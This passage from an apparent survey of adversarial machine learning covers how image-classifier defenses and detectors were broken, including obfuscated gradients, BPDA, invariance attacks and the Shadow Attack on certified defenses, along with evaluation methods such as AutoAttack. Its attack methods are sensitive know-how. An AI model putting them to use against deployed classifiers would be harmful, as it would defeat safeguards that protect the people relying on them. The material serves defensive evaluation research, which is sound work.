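F_r(x) is the list of class probabilities from one run. If every run gives (0.9, 0.1), U is 0. If half the runs give (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Carlini and Wagner first tried the kind of combined loss that had worked against other detectors, but this detector still caught 60 percent of their images. They attributed this to the probabilities used to compute U, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no fixed weight suits them. They then averaged the margin loss over several fixed choices of neurons and succeeded 98 percent of the time. If they had stopped after the first loss, they might have mistakenly reported that U captures a real signature of adversarial images.

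They concluded that no known property intrinsically separates adversarial images from ordinary ones. This did not require a new search procedure, because adversarial examples that lack a property refute the claim that all of them have it, however the attacker found them. A single refutation would have been little evidence against the next detector, but the failure of so many different signatures gives reason to doubt a new one. The warning about MNIST came entirely from diagnosis, since an attack alone would not have shown that the black frame was responsible.

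The study is therefore a counterexample to Carlini's later view that breaks by plain gradient descent have few general lessons, at least if we count gradient descent on a custom loss as plain. The lesson is weaker for digits than for photographs, because on MNIST the changes that evaded the density and dropout detectors were large enough for people to begin to notice. The conclusion also covers only the properties that the ten defenses used, and Carlini and Wagner could not rule out an intrinsic difference that nobody had thought of. They considered randomization the most promising direction for future defenses.

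### Seven defenses with the same flaw

Two randomized defenses were among those that Athalye and colleagues broke the following year. They examined nine papers from ICLR 2018, all those with a claim of white-box robustness and no proof, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They distinguished three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because a step is not differentiable or the arithmetic is unstable.
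- Stochastic gradients change from one evaluation to the next because the defense uses random numbers.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become uselessly small or large in the course of a very long computation.

| Defense | Gradient problem | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | 5% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | 0% |
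| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | 15% |

The figures can't be used to rank the defenses, because the datasets and limits differ. Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. They could not refute the claims for the other two, both forms of adversarial training. The claim for the cascade version was only 16 percent accuracy, at a limit where ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70 percent. The study covered every eligible paper from one conference, so seven in nine is a real rate of broken defenses for that conference, unlike the count from the thirteen defenses of 2020.

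Thermometer encoding grew out of the theory that networks are too linear. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031, and 80 percent when they combined it with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce these figures to 0 and 30 percent. Adversarial training without the encoding achieves well over 30 percent. Breaking up the inputs in this way therefore did not help, but the theory may still be right, because the network behind the encoding can still add up many small effects.

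Defense-GAN relied on a different theory, that adversarial images lie outside the set of realistic images. It uses a generator trained to produce pictures of digits. The defense replaces each input with the nearest picture the generator can produce, then classifies that picture. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures, which were close to a real digit but got the wrong label. A perfect version of the defense would leave these pictures unchanged, so its accuracy would be 0 percent. The actual defense uses an imperfect search to find the nearest picture, so it alters even these. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded against this version 45 percent of the time. The remaining accuracy therefore came from the flawed search, not from the idea behind the defense.

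New attack techniques contributed more here than they had in 2017. The designers of thermometer encoding had found that adversarial examples made on another network lowered accuracy to 67 percent, below the 80 percent they reported for white-box attacks. That older kind of attack showed that the 80 percent was wrong, but it took BPDA to lower accuracy to 30 percent. The general lesson still came from diagnosing the cause that the seven breaks shared. Digitized colours, random resizing and image generators have little in common, so without the diagnosis the breaks might have seemed unrelated. Once the designers of later defenses knew the common cause, they could check for it.

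Most of the study's lessons are about evaluating defenses. The adversarial examples among the generator's images are an exception, because they are evidence against a theory of what adversarial examples are.

### When the true label changes

A limit on the size of a change is supposed to guarantee that the picture still shows the same thing. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, looked for changes within the limit that violate this assumption. Let O(x) be the label that people give to x. An invariance-based adversarial example x* satisfies

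f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

A classifier can keep its answer even though the correct answer has changed. For example, a classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, with a threshold of 0.5, resists most small changes to MNIST digits. But an attacker can add grey strokes of brightness 0.4 that turn a "1" into a "4" for any human reader. The threshold erases these strokes, so the classifier still answers "1".

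A classifier that ignores relevant features can be made to change its answer when the correct class stays the same, or to keep its answer when the correct class changes. Jacobsen and colleagues studied points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a classifier that measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates. An attacker can move a point along the outer sphere until much of its length lies in the ignored coordinates, and the classifier then wrongly places it on the inner sphere. An attacker can also start with a point on the inner sphere and add about 0.83 in an ignored coordinate. Since 1² + 0.83² ≈ 1.3², the point is now on the outer sphere, but the classifier's answer stays the same. Testing only for changed answers would miss this second error.

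In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) used this weakness to attack a certified defense. The defense provably gives the test-set label to at least 87 percent of MNIST digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The attack searches the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, then changes the original towards that image as far as the limit permits. It doesn't use the classifier or its gradients. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

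Forty people then labeled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. With a limit of 0.4, at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new label for 37 percent of the automatically altered images and 88 percent of the handmade ones. The certified classifier gave the original label to 96 percent of the automatically altered images, but it agreed with the human labels on 63 percent (60 percent in the paper's introduction). On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

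The proof correctly shows that the classifier's answer stays the same, but for many of these images the answer should have changed. Robustness training made this problem worse. For images that were automatically altered within a limit of 0.4 and that people then gave a new label, an undefended network agreed with the new label 51 percent of the time, compared with 8 to 27 percent for five robust models. Even a network adversarially trained with a limit of 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended one to these attacks at limits of 0.3 and above.

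Choosing a better limit would not solve the problem in general. Suppose the closest picture with a different true label is 3 units from the original, and another picture, 5 units away, still has the original label. A classifier robust up to 5 units must get the closer picture wrong, while one robust only up to 2 units may get the farther one wrong. This happens whenever the measure of distance disagrees with human judgement, as norms do. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple by a change of L2 length 19, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible. They also showed that a distance measure without such disagreements would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any picture correctly by giving it the label of the nearest correctly labeled example.

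The practical effect depends on how large a change the attacker is allowed to make. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which models resisted large changes. They warn that some CIFAR-10 defenses aim for a limit of 32/255, which is large enough to turn an image of one class into an image of another. However, that is four times the usual limit.

The attack required a new question but hardly any new technique, and the image editor was more effective than the algorithm. The defense's claim of 87 percent robust accuracy still holds if "correct" means matching the test set's labels, but the attack shows it is false if "correct" means that people would agree with the classifier.

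### Certificates for mislabeled images

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, made the opposite kind of change, one that people barely notice although its norm is far larger than the certified radius. Their Shadow Attack replaces PGD's fixed limit with penalties:

maximize L(x + δ) − λ_c · C(δ) − λ_tv · TV(δ) − λ_s · Dissim(δ)

The attack's C term penalizes large overall shifts in a colour, its TV term penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, and its Dissim term penalizes changes that treat red, green and blue differently. Together they leave a smooth lightening or darkening, like a shadow. Against randomized smoothing, the attacker chooses a wrong label and lowers the average loss for that label over 400 noisy copies of the image. If the classifier then assigns the wrong label to nearly all noisy copies, the defense certifies that label with a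 large radius.

On CIFAR-10, these certificates were stronger on average than those for unaltered images. At one noise level, the mean radius was 0.65 for the attacked images and 0.47 for the unaltered ones. Ghiasi and colleagues describe this as a general result, but in their ImageNet tests it held only at the lowest noise level, where the mean radii were 0.31 and 0.30. At the highest, the mean radius was 0.64 for the attacked images and 1.04 for the unaltered ones. The attack may have been weaker on ImageNet because the team tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes for each image.

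The Shadow Attack makes changes larger than the radius that the designers specified, so it does not refute any certificate. It shows that an operator cannot treat a large certified radius as evidence that an image is genuine or its label correct. This follows from the definition of a certificate, but the attack also showed that mislabeled images with large certified radii are easy to make and can look natural. Certificates can even help an attacker search for the smallest adversarial change, because the certified radius is a lower bound on its size. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses this information. It finds the smallest adversarial example 74 percent more often than comparable attacks, and its median change is more than 10 percent smaller.

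### Patterns that people do not use

One of the most influential explanations of adversarial examples did not come from breaking a defense. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that images contain non-robust features, patterns that predict the correct class well but change completely under tiny alterations. People don't notice these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy rewards it for using them. An attacker who alters a cat picture to make a network label it "dog" would then be adding patterns that are real evidence for "dog".

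In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks entirely on adversarial images. A cat picture altered to be classified as a dog, for example, still looked like a cat to people but was labeled "dog" in the new training set. The networks trained this way classified unaltered pictures well, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). If the adversarial changes had been meaningless quirks of the network under attack, a second network could not have learned anything about dogs from these images. In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features from the training images. Ordinary training on those images produced networks that were less vulnerable but also less accurate.

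*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of the set with misleading labels. In one, the attacker chose the target classes at random, so only a picture's non-robust features, not its visible content, predicted its label. In the other, each original class had a fixed target, so a network could also learn the rule "what looks like a cat is a dog". That rule would give wrong answers on real photographs, but the networks learned the non-robust features anyway.

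The theory also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would pick up similar patterns. It could explain some of the detector failures too. If an adversarial change adds real features of another class, the image's activations should resemble that class, as they did in most CIFAR-10 cases in the ten-detector study.

Tramèr and colleagues found the opposite problem in MNIST, where some features are too robust. The number of bright pixels in a picture, for example, is a good clue that it shows an "8", and the clue stays reliable when each pixel changes by up to 0.4, but people don't use it to define an "8". In their simple model of how this happens, the true class depends only on a feature that is either 0.5 or −0.5. A second feature is 1 or −1 and almost always has the same sign as the first in the cleaned-up training data, but this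 match is rarely reliable in the world. A classifier that uses only the second feature withstands changes of up to 0.99, although a change of just over 0.5 can alter the true class. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data reduced the problem, but models trained to withstand large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, derived a general result about detectors by proof. Suppose a detection defense is robust up to a distance ε for some image x. This means that it accepts x and labels it correctly, and that it labels every image within ε of x correctly or rejects it. Tramèr used such a detector to build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to ε/2:

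1. Run the detection defense on the input x̂. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for any accepted image x′ within ε/2 of x̂, and use the label of x′.

The proof is short. An attacker may move x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂, so the original x lies within ε/2 of x̂. The defense accepts x, so the search always has something to find. It might find some other accepted image x′ first, but by the triangle inequality

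d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The defense correctly labels every accepted image within ε of x, so it labels x′ correctly. The same argument appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The search in step 2 is impractical for a deep network because it has to solve a hard optimization problem for each rejected image. This makes the classifier slow, but it needs no further training data. Tramèr also proved a converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be used to build a slow detector robust up to ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labeled image within ε/2. If it accepted a wrongly labeled input at distance ε from x, the point halfway between them would need two different labels.

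The theorem lets readers check claims about detectors against the better-tested results for classifiers. The share of images on which a detection defense fails is at most the sum of its rates of false positives, missed attacks and ordinary classification errors. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20, 19 and 5 percent for L2 changes of up to 4, so its claimed robustness was at least 56 percent. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 56 percent robust accuracy for changes of up to 2, while the best known classifier had 10 percent.

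Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers more robust than any known at the time. Three of the 12 came from papers whose detectors Carlini and Wagner had broken in 2017. None of the 14 papers mentioned that its results implied a breakthrough in classification. Most had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr thinks weak evaluation is a more likely explanation for the results than a real breakthrough.

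The theorem does not prove these claims false, since a slow classifier might be more robust than the fast ones we know how to build. Tramèr argues this is unlikely, because a lack of data, rather than computation, seems to limit robustness. Adversarial training can reach 100 percent robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images while doing much worse on new ones. Certified defenses, whose numbers are reliable, also fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier he considered had 39 percent accuracy at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37 percent at 8/255.

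The same check casts doubt on the newer detectors that Lapid and colleagues trained against orthogonal PGD. The team reported a 1 percent attack success rate on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 16/255, with 5 percent false positives. Even if the underlying classifier mislabeled 10 percent of ordinary images, these results would imply a classifier with 84 percent robust accuracy at 8/255. The best classifier on RobustBench has 75.28 percent.

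A claim that passes the theorem's check may still be false. The honeypot defense caught at least 94 percent of adversarial images, with 5 percent false positives and a clean error of 13.1 percent on CIFAR-10. Its claim at 8/255 therefore implies a classifier with about 76 percent accuracy at 4/255. That is slightly below the 79 percent that Tramèr gives as the best result then available, so it passed. The other defense that passed was The Odds are Odd, one of the thirteen defenses of 2020. Attackers broke both completely. The theorem can help identify implausible claims before anyone attacks a defense, but plausible claims still need to be tested with an attack.

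### Which explanations still stand

Two older explanations of adversarial examples now seem incomplete. The linear explanation does not account for the feature adversaries of Sabour and colleagues. Defense-GAN's own generator produced adversarial digits, which challenges the idea that adversarial examples are unrealistic images that a good enough model of real images would expose.

Non-robust features remain a standard explanation for adversarial examples. *Ignition Phase* (2025), a paper on faster adversarial training, starts from the premise that networks are vulnerable mainly because they rely on such features, but it does not provide a new test of that premise.

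*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that the explanation is incomplete. Some adversarial examples exploit features of the data, while others, which the paper calls adversarial bugs, exploit blind spots in one network's weights. Such a bug should transfer poorly, because another network would have different blind spots. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 figures are compatible with this. On MNIST, a change of average length 2.05 fooled a network whose weights they knew, but reliable transfer to a second network took 5.1. The extra length does not prove that the smaller changes were bugs, since two networks may also rely on the same features to different degrees.

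If some adversarial examples come from non-robust features and others from bugs, removing non-robust features from the training data would leave the bugs in place. An attacker could still exploit the bugs, and the final accuracy figure would not show that the defense had partly worked.

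## If known attacks fail, how can one tell whether the defense is robust?

Known attacks can fail because the defense is robust or because the evaluator applied them badly, and the reported accuracy is high either way. Anyone who says that only a new attack could break a defense is therefore also claiming that the known ones were applied properly. Researchers can test that claim in several ways.

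### Comparing attacks with one another

The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues is based largely on the rule that if one attack can do everything another can, it should succeed at least as often. If it succeeds less often, that attack is faulty.

- An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, because it can reach every image that the single step reaches. If it does worse, its steps may be too large or the gradients may mislead it. Plotting the loss after every step helps to tell, since the loss should mostly rise.
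- Accuracy should fall to chance when the limit is large enough, because the attacker can then replace the picture with a different one. Sabre's impossible numbers violated this rule. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 already makes most images unrecognizable.
- Gradient-free attacks should not beat gradient-based ones, because a white-box attacker knows everything that a gradient-free attacker knows, and the gradients as well. If the Boundary Attack finds an adversarial example that PGD misses, the likely cause is gradient masking.

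The cat classifier with the rounding step, which PGD cannot fool, fails the last of these tests. Suppose the three coordinates start at multiples of 0.1 and an evaluator tries random changes of up to 0.1. Each coordinate rounds to the value the attacker needs in a quarter of the tries, so about one try in 64 (4 × 4 × 4) produces the label "truck". Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image.

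They also advise evaluators to make these comparisons image by image, because an average can hide images on which only the weaker attack works. Other items on the list check a single attack. Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate, and an attack on a randomized defense should succeed once the evaluator fixes the random numbers.

A violation is strong evidence of a faulty attack, but passing proves little, and Carlini and colleagues call their checklist items "neither necessary nor sufficient". Both attacks in a comparison may fail for the same reason. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) describes a defense that adjusts each input to make the classifier more confident in the answer it already favours. This never changes the answer, so it cannot add robustness, but it makes the classifier highly confident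 almost everywhere, which flattens the loss. PGD then has trouble, and so does Square, a gradient-free attack that relies on the classifier's scores, so an evaluator who compared the two might see nothing suspicious. Adversarial examples made on the underlying classifier still fool the defended one, which is why the checklist also includes a transfer attack.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designers who tune the attacks on their own defense may stop too early. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed the tuning. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

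- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with a step size that adapts to the progress of the search.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search on another loss, the difference of logits ratio.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the classifier's scores.

The difference of logits ratio is the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct class's logit, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If a cat picture has logits of 10 for "cat", 5 for "truck" and 2 for "dog", the ratio starts at (5 − 10)/(10 − 2) = −0.625, and the attacker has to raise it above zero. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so the inflated logits that defensive distillation produces do not stall the attack.

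Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from recent papers. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, often by more than 10 points.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a leaderboard of the same name, which tests submitted models with AutoAttack. Bunzel calls the leaderboard the most widely used standard benchmark for robustness. It also automates one of the checklist's comparisons, flagging a model as possibly misjudged if its robust accuracy is lower under Square than under the three gradient-based attacks.

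A fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to a new kind of defense. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues ran the two APGD attacks on seven defenses with known weaknesses, then repaired the attack originally used against each defense. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 test images, in percent.

| Defense | Original attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
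| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one of its tests) | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep Neural Rejection, a detector | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

Neither loss is reliably better. The logit ratio defeats distillation, where cross-entropy is useless, but cross-entropy does far better against the two detectors. Together, the two attacks come close to the repaired attack on four defenses. On the other three, which randomize the input, make the loss jump or block the gradient, they leave robust accuracy at 12 to 51 percent. Pintor and colleagues did not run FAB or Square in this comparison, so the full AutoAttack might have done better. But Square also depends on the classifier's scores, which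 are noisy in a randomized defense.

### Watching how a search fails

The repairs in the table came from a procedure that looks for six signs of failure during the search:

| Sign | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the troublesome step in the backward pass (BPDA) |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10 percent or more on average | Average over random draws (EOT) |
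| Silent success | The search passed through an adversarial example but ended on a correctly labeled image | Keep the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps still brought at least 1 percent of the total improvement in the loss | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute model but not the defense | Use a loss that covers the whole defense |
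| Failure without a limit | The attack fails even when it may change the image at will | Use another loss |

The test for unstable predictions compares the loss L₀ at the image with the losses L₁ to L_s at s = 100 random points very close to it:

V = (1/s) · Σᵢ | (L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀ |

Suppose the loss is 0.50 at the image and there are only two nearby points, with losses of 0.60 and 0.45. These differ from the loss at the image by 20 and 10 percent, which makes V 15 percent. The evaluator should therefore average over random draws before going further.

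Silent success is a common programming error. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD implementations of the four most popular attack libraries, which return the last image of the search instead of the best one. In the original evaluation of the random input transformations, this error hid successful attacks on 33 percent of the images.

PGD produced none of the six signs on an undefended network, whose accuracy fell to 0 percent, or on an adversarially trained one, whose accuracy fell to 48 percent. On k-Winners-Take-All, two signs remained after repairs to the attack had lowered accuracy to 9 percent. They correctly indicated that the attack could still be improved, since Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced such a network's accuracy to 0.16 percent with an attack that needed more computation.

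The procedure is less helpful with robust models. When Pintor and colleagues ran the APGD attacks on six recent defenses, most of them from RobustBench, the attack without a limit failed on at least two of the ten images they tried for each model. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. But they did not build better attacks on these models, so this result doesn't show whether the published accuracies are wrong by 30 points or by a fraction of one. They also warn that the absence of all six signs does not rule out a stronger attack. The repairs for the last two signs also require someone to design a new loss by hand.

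The path an attack takes during its search is easy to overinterpret. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded each of 20 PGD steps against three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothes. One network was trained normally, and the other two were trained adversarially with perturbation limits of 0.1 and 0.2.

| Training | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
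|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, limit 0.1 | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, limit 0.2 | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The loss rose similarly on the two adversarially trained networks, to 0.39 and 0.44, as one would expect, because the attacks used a limit of 0.1, where the two networks are almost equally robust. Durgule infers that loss curves do not reliably distinguish strong models from weak ones, since the robust accuracy of these two differs by 60 points, but that gap is at a limit of 0.2.

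Durgule's comparison of gradient directions between successive steps is more informative. The cosine similarity was 0.76 from the start on the network trained at 0.1 and only 0.20 on the network trained at 0.2, even though the second network was at least as robust. Gradients that keep changing direction therefore do not by themselves show that a defense masks gradients. The study covers one small architecture and one dataset, and its strongest attack was 20-step PGD with three random starts.

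### Planting an adversarial example

The most direct test of an attack is to run it where the evaluator knows that an adversarial example exists. The 2019 checklist had recommended trying new attacks on deliberately broken models, and Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues developed a way to build such a model from almost any defense in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). Their method plants a weakness to test the attack, whereas Shan and colleagues had planted weaknesses in a classifier to catch attackers.

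For each test image, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw random images around the original. Some lie well inside the limit, for instance with changes below 4/255, and at least one lies exactly on it, at 8/255.
2. Keep the whole defended network except its last layer, and compute the activations for all these images.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, "inner" and "boundary", until it separates the two groups perfectly. If that is impossible, skip the image.
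4. Run the designers' attack on the new classifier, starting from the original image.

An adversarial example certainly exists, because the original image belongs to the inner class and the image on the boundary, which is within the perturbation limit, belongs to the other class. Any part of the model before the last layer that might mask gradients is still in place. The attack's test score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95.

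An attack might pass only because the new classifier is easy to fool, so Zimmermann and colleagues also try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries. If these succeed nearly as often, a high score is weak evidence that the attack is good. Adding inner images or moving the dividing line closer to the planted example makes the test harder, but if it is too hard, even a good attack fails. They recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack passes, then checking that random changes do much worse.

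Detection defenses need two versions of the test. In the first, the planted example evades the detector, and the attack has to find an example that also evades it. An attack that ignores the detector might pass this version by luck, because a detector built for the original task may reject almost nothing in the new one. The second version therefore requires the attack to find an adversarial example that the detector rejects. Only an attack that takes the detector into account should pass both.

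They applied the test to the evaluations of thirteen published defenses, a set that partly overlaps with the thirteen of 2020. Eleven evaluations failed. Nobody had yet broken two of those defenses, so the test could make a prediction about them:

- For a defense by Sarkar and colleagues, the designers' attack found the planted example 4 percent of the time. The evaluation code had let part of the network keep adjusting itself during the attack. With that part frozen and 75 steps instead of 20, the score rose to 1.0, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15 percent to at most 1 percent.
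- For a detector by Yang and colleagues, the scores were 0.26 and 0.63, because the attack had ignored the detector. An attack that imitated the activations of an ordinary image scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99 percent to below 12.

Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct label, so when the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The planted test cannot detect this mistake because the classifier it builds labels every original image correctly. In the other evaluation, random changes succeeded more than 75 percent of the time, and nobody managed to make the test harder.

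An attack can also fail the test and still break a defense. Four of the improved attacks that had broken these defenses scored below 0.95, including Bryniarski and colleagues' attack on the honeypot defense. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that an even stronger attack on that defense exists. The test checks the attack and doesn't estimate the defense's true accuracy. It also assumes that the model has a last layer the evaluator can retrain, so designers of unusual architectures have to develop their own version.

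### A defense that was partly robust

One defense shows what these tests can add to a good AutoAttack result. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) presents a classifier inspired by the small, constant movements of the human eye. It receives four versions of each picture at once, with widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. The classifier adds noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour.

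They had also noticed that an attack which makes a network see a dog as a car mostly fails to mislead its earlier layers. They therefore let many layers vote, using a rule called CrossMax. A plain average would allow one badly fooled layer to decide the outcome. Suppose three layers give these scores:

| | Cat | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 2 |
| Layer B | 4 | 2 |
| Layer C (fooled) | 0 | 20 |

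The averages are 3 for "cat" and 8 for "truck". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from both of its scores, which gives (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts the highest value in each column, which is 0 for both, and takes the median of each column. The result is 0 for "cat" and −2 for "truck", so CrossMax predicts "cat" despite the fooled layer.

Without adversarial training, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of about 72 percent on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adding some adversarial training raised the figures to 78 and 51 percent, above the best results of the time. When they optimized an image towards a class, recognizable features of that class appeared in it. They took this as a further sign of robustness because they hypothesized that a model whose adversarial changes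 make sense to people will also resist attack.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that two known tests would have given reason to doubt the defense's robustness. In the first, a plot of the loss around an image showed extremely sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the random numbers constant. In the second, the original attack found a planted adversarial example only 60 percent of the time.

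They trained the defense with the designers' published code and attacked it in stages. The larger models that produced the highest published figures were not available. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| The same, on a copy that averages the layers | 32.6 | 22.2 |
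| With gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| With the margin loss and more draws | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Combined with a second attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The largest single drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while making the adversarial images. Zhang and colleagues then tested these images on the complete defense, including CrossMax, and the images fooled it too. Without this test, the drop could have meant that CrossMax was the source of the robustness and that the attack had only beaten a weaker version of the defense. The result shows that CrossMax had made these adversarial examples harder to find but had not removed them.

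About 51 of the 61.8 points of accuracy that remained under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 were therefore due to masking, and the attack that showed this used only existing techniques. The remaining 10.9 points are an upper bound on robustness, but an undefended network normally ends at zero, so some of the robustness is probably real. It is far less than adversarial training provides. The meaningful-looking changes were a poor guide to robustness, as they had been with ME-Net, which also had low robustness.

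The re-evaluation had a serious error of its own at first. Its original version, from November 2024, reported a robust accuracy close to zero. According to *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025), the attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. After four rounds the change had grown to about 30/255, and after 20 it could have reached 160/255. The resulting images were outside the threat model, so they did not break the defense.

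The attackers acknowledged the mistake, thanked Fort and published the corrected figures above. Their new program saves the adversarial images to disk, and a separate program measures the changes and runs the original defense on the saved images.

In his reply, Fort reported a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20 percent on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model that uses all 54 layers of its network. This doesn't contradict the 13.6 percent, which is for another model. He also showed a lecture audience two images that his classifier had misclassified after changes within the proper limit: a house classified as a road and a sea classified as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly agreed with the classifier. Fort argues that such cases should perhaps not count as failures. Jacobsen and colleagues had raised the same problem for much larger changes, but two selected images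 and a short list of answers cannot show how often it occurs at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues found that some, but not all, of their own changes resembled the new class.

### An error that the defense takes back

AutoAttack can also fail without masking, because its attacks are designed for the wrong objective, which is to make some other class score higher than the correct one. Some recent defenses add a dummy class for every real class, so a ten-class classifier has twenty outputs, and train the network to classify adversarial images of cats as "dummy cat". The defense then reports "dummy cat" as "cat".

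Suppose a picture scores 3 for "cat", 1 for "truck" and 2 for "dummy cat". The easiest way to push another class above "cat" is to raise "dummy cat" to 4. The attack has then reached its goal, but the final label is still correct. With K real classes, where class y + K is the dummy of class y, the attacker actually needs

max(z_y, z_{y+K}) < the largest logit among all other classes

Against these defenses, AutoAttack's objective is an inconsistent loss of the kind that Tramèr and colleagues had found in many earlier evaluations. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, replaced it with a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for the real class and one for its dummy:

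α · L(z, y) + (1 − α) · L(z, y + K), with α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (z_y − z_{y+K})))

They also rescale the logits to avoid rounding errors. The weight α directs more of the attack at whichever of the two classes has the higher logit. With c = 2, a real class whose logit is 1 higher than its dummy's gets 88 percent of the weight, and each gets half when the logits are equal. With a very large c, the attack targets only the class with the higher logit and works less well.

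The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for three kinds of adversarial training, each combined with dummy classes.

| Training method | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, 4,900 steps | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 88.81 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
| MART | 80.65 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 |
| Consistency-AT | 89.51 | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 |

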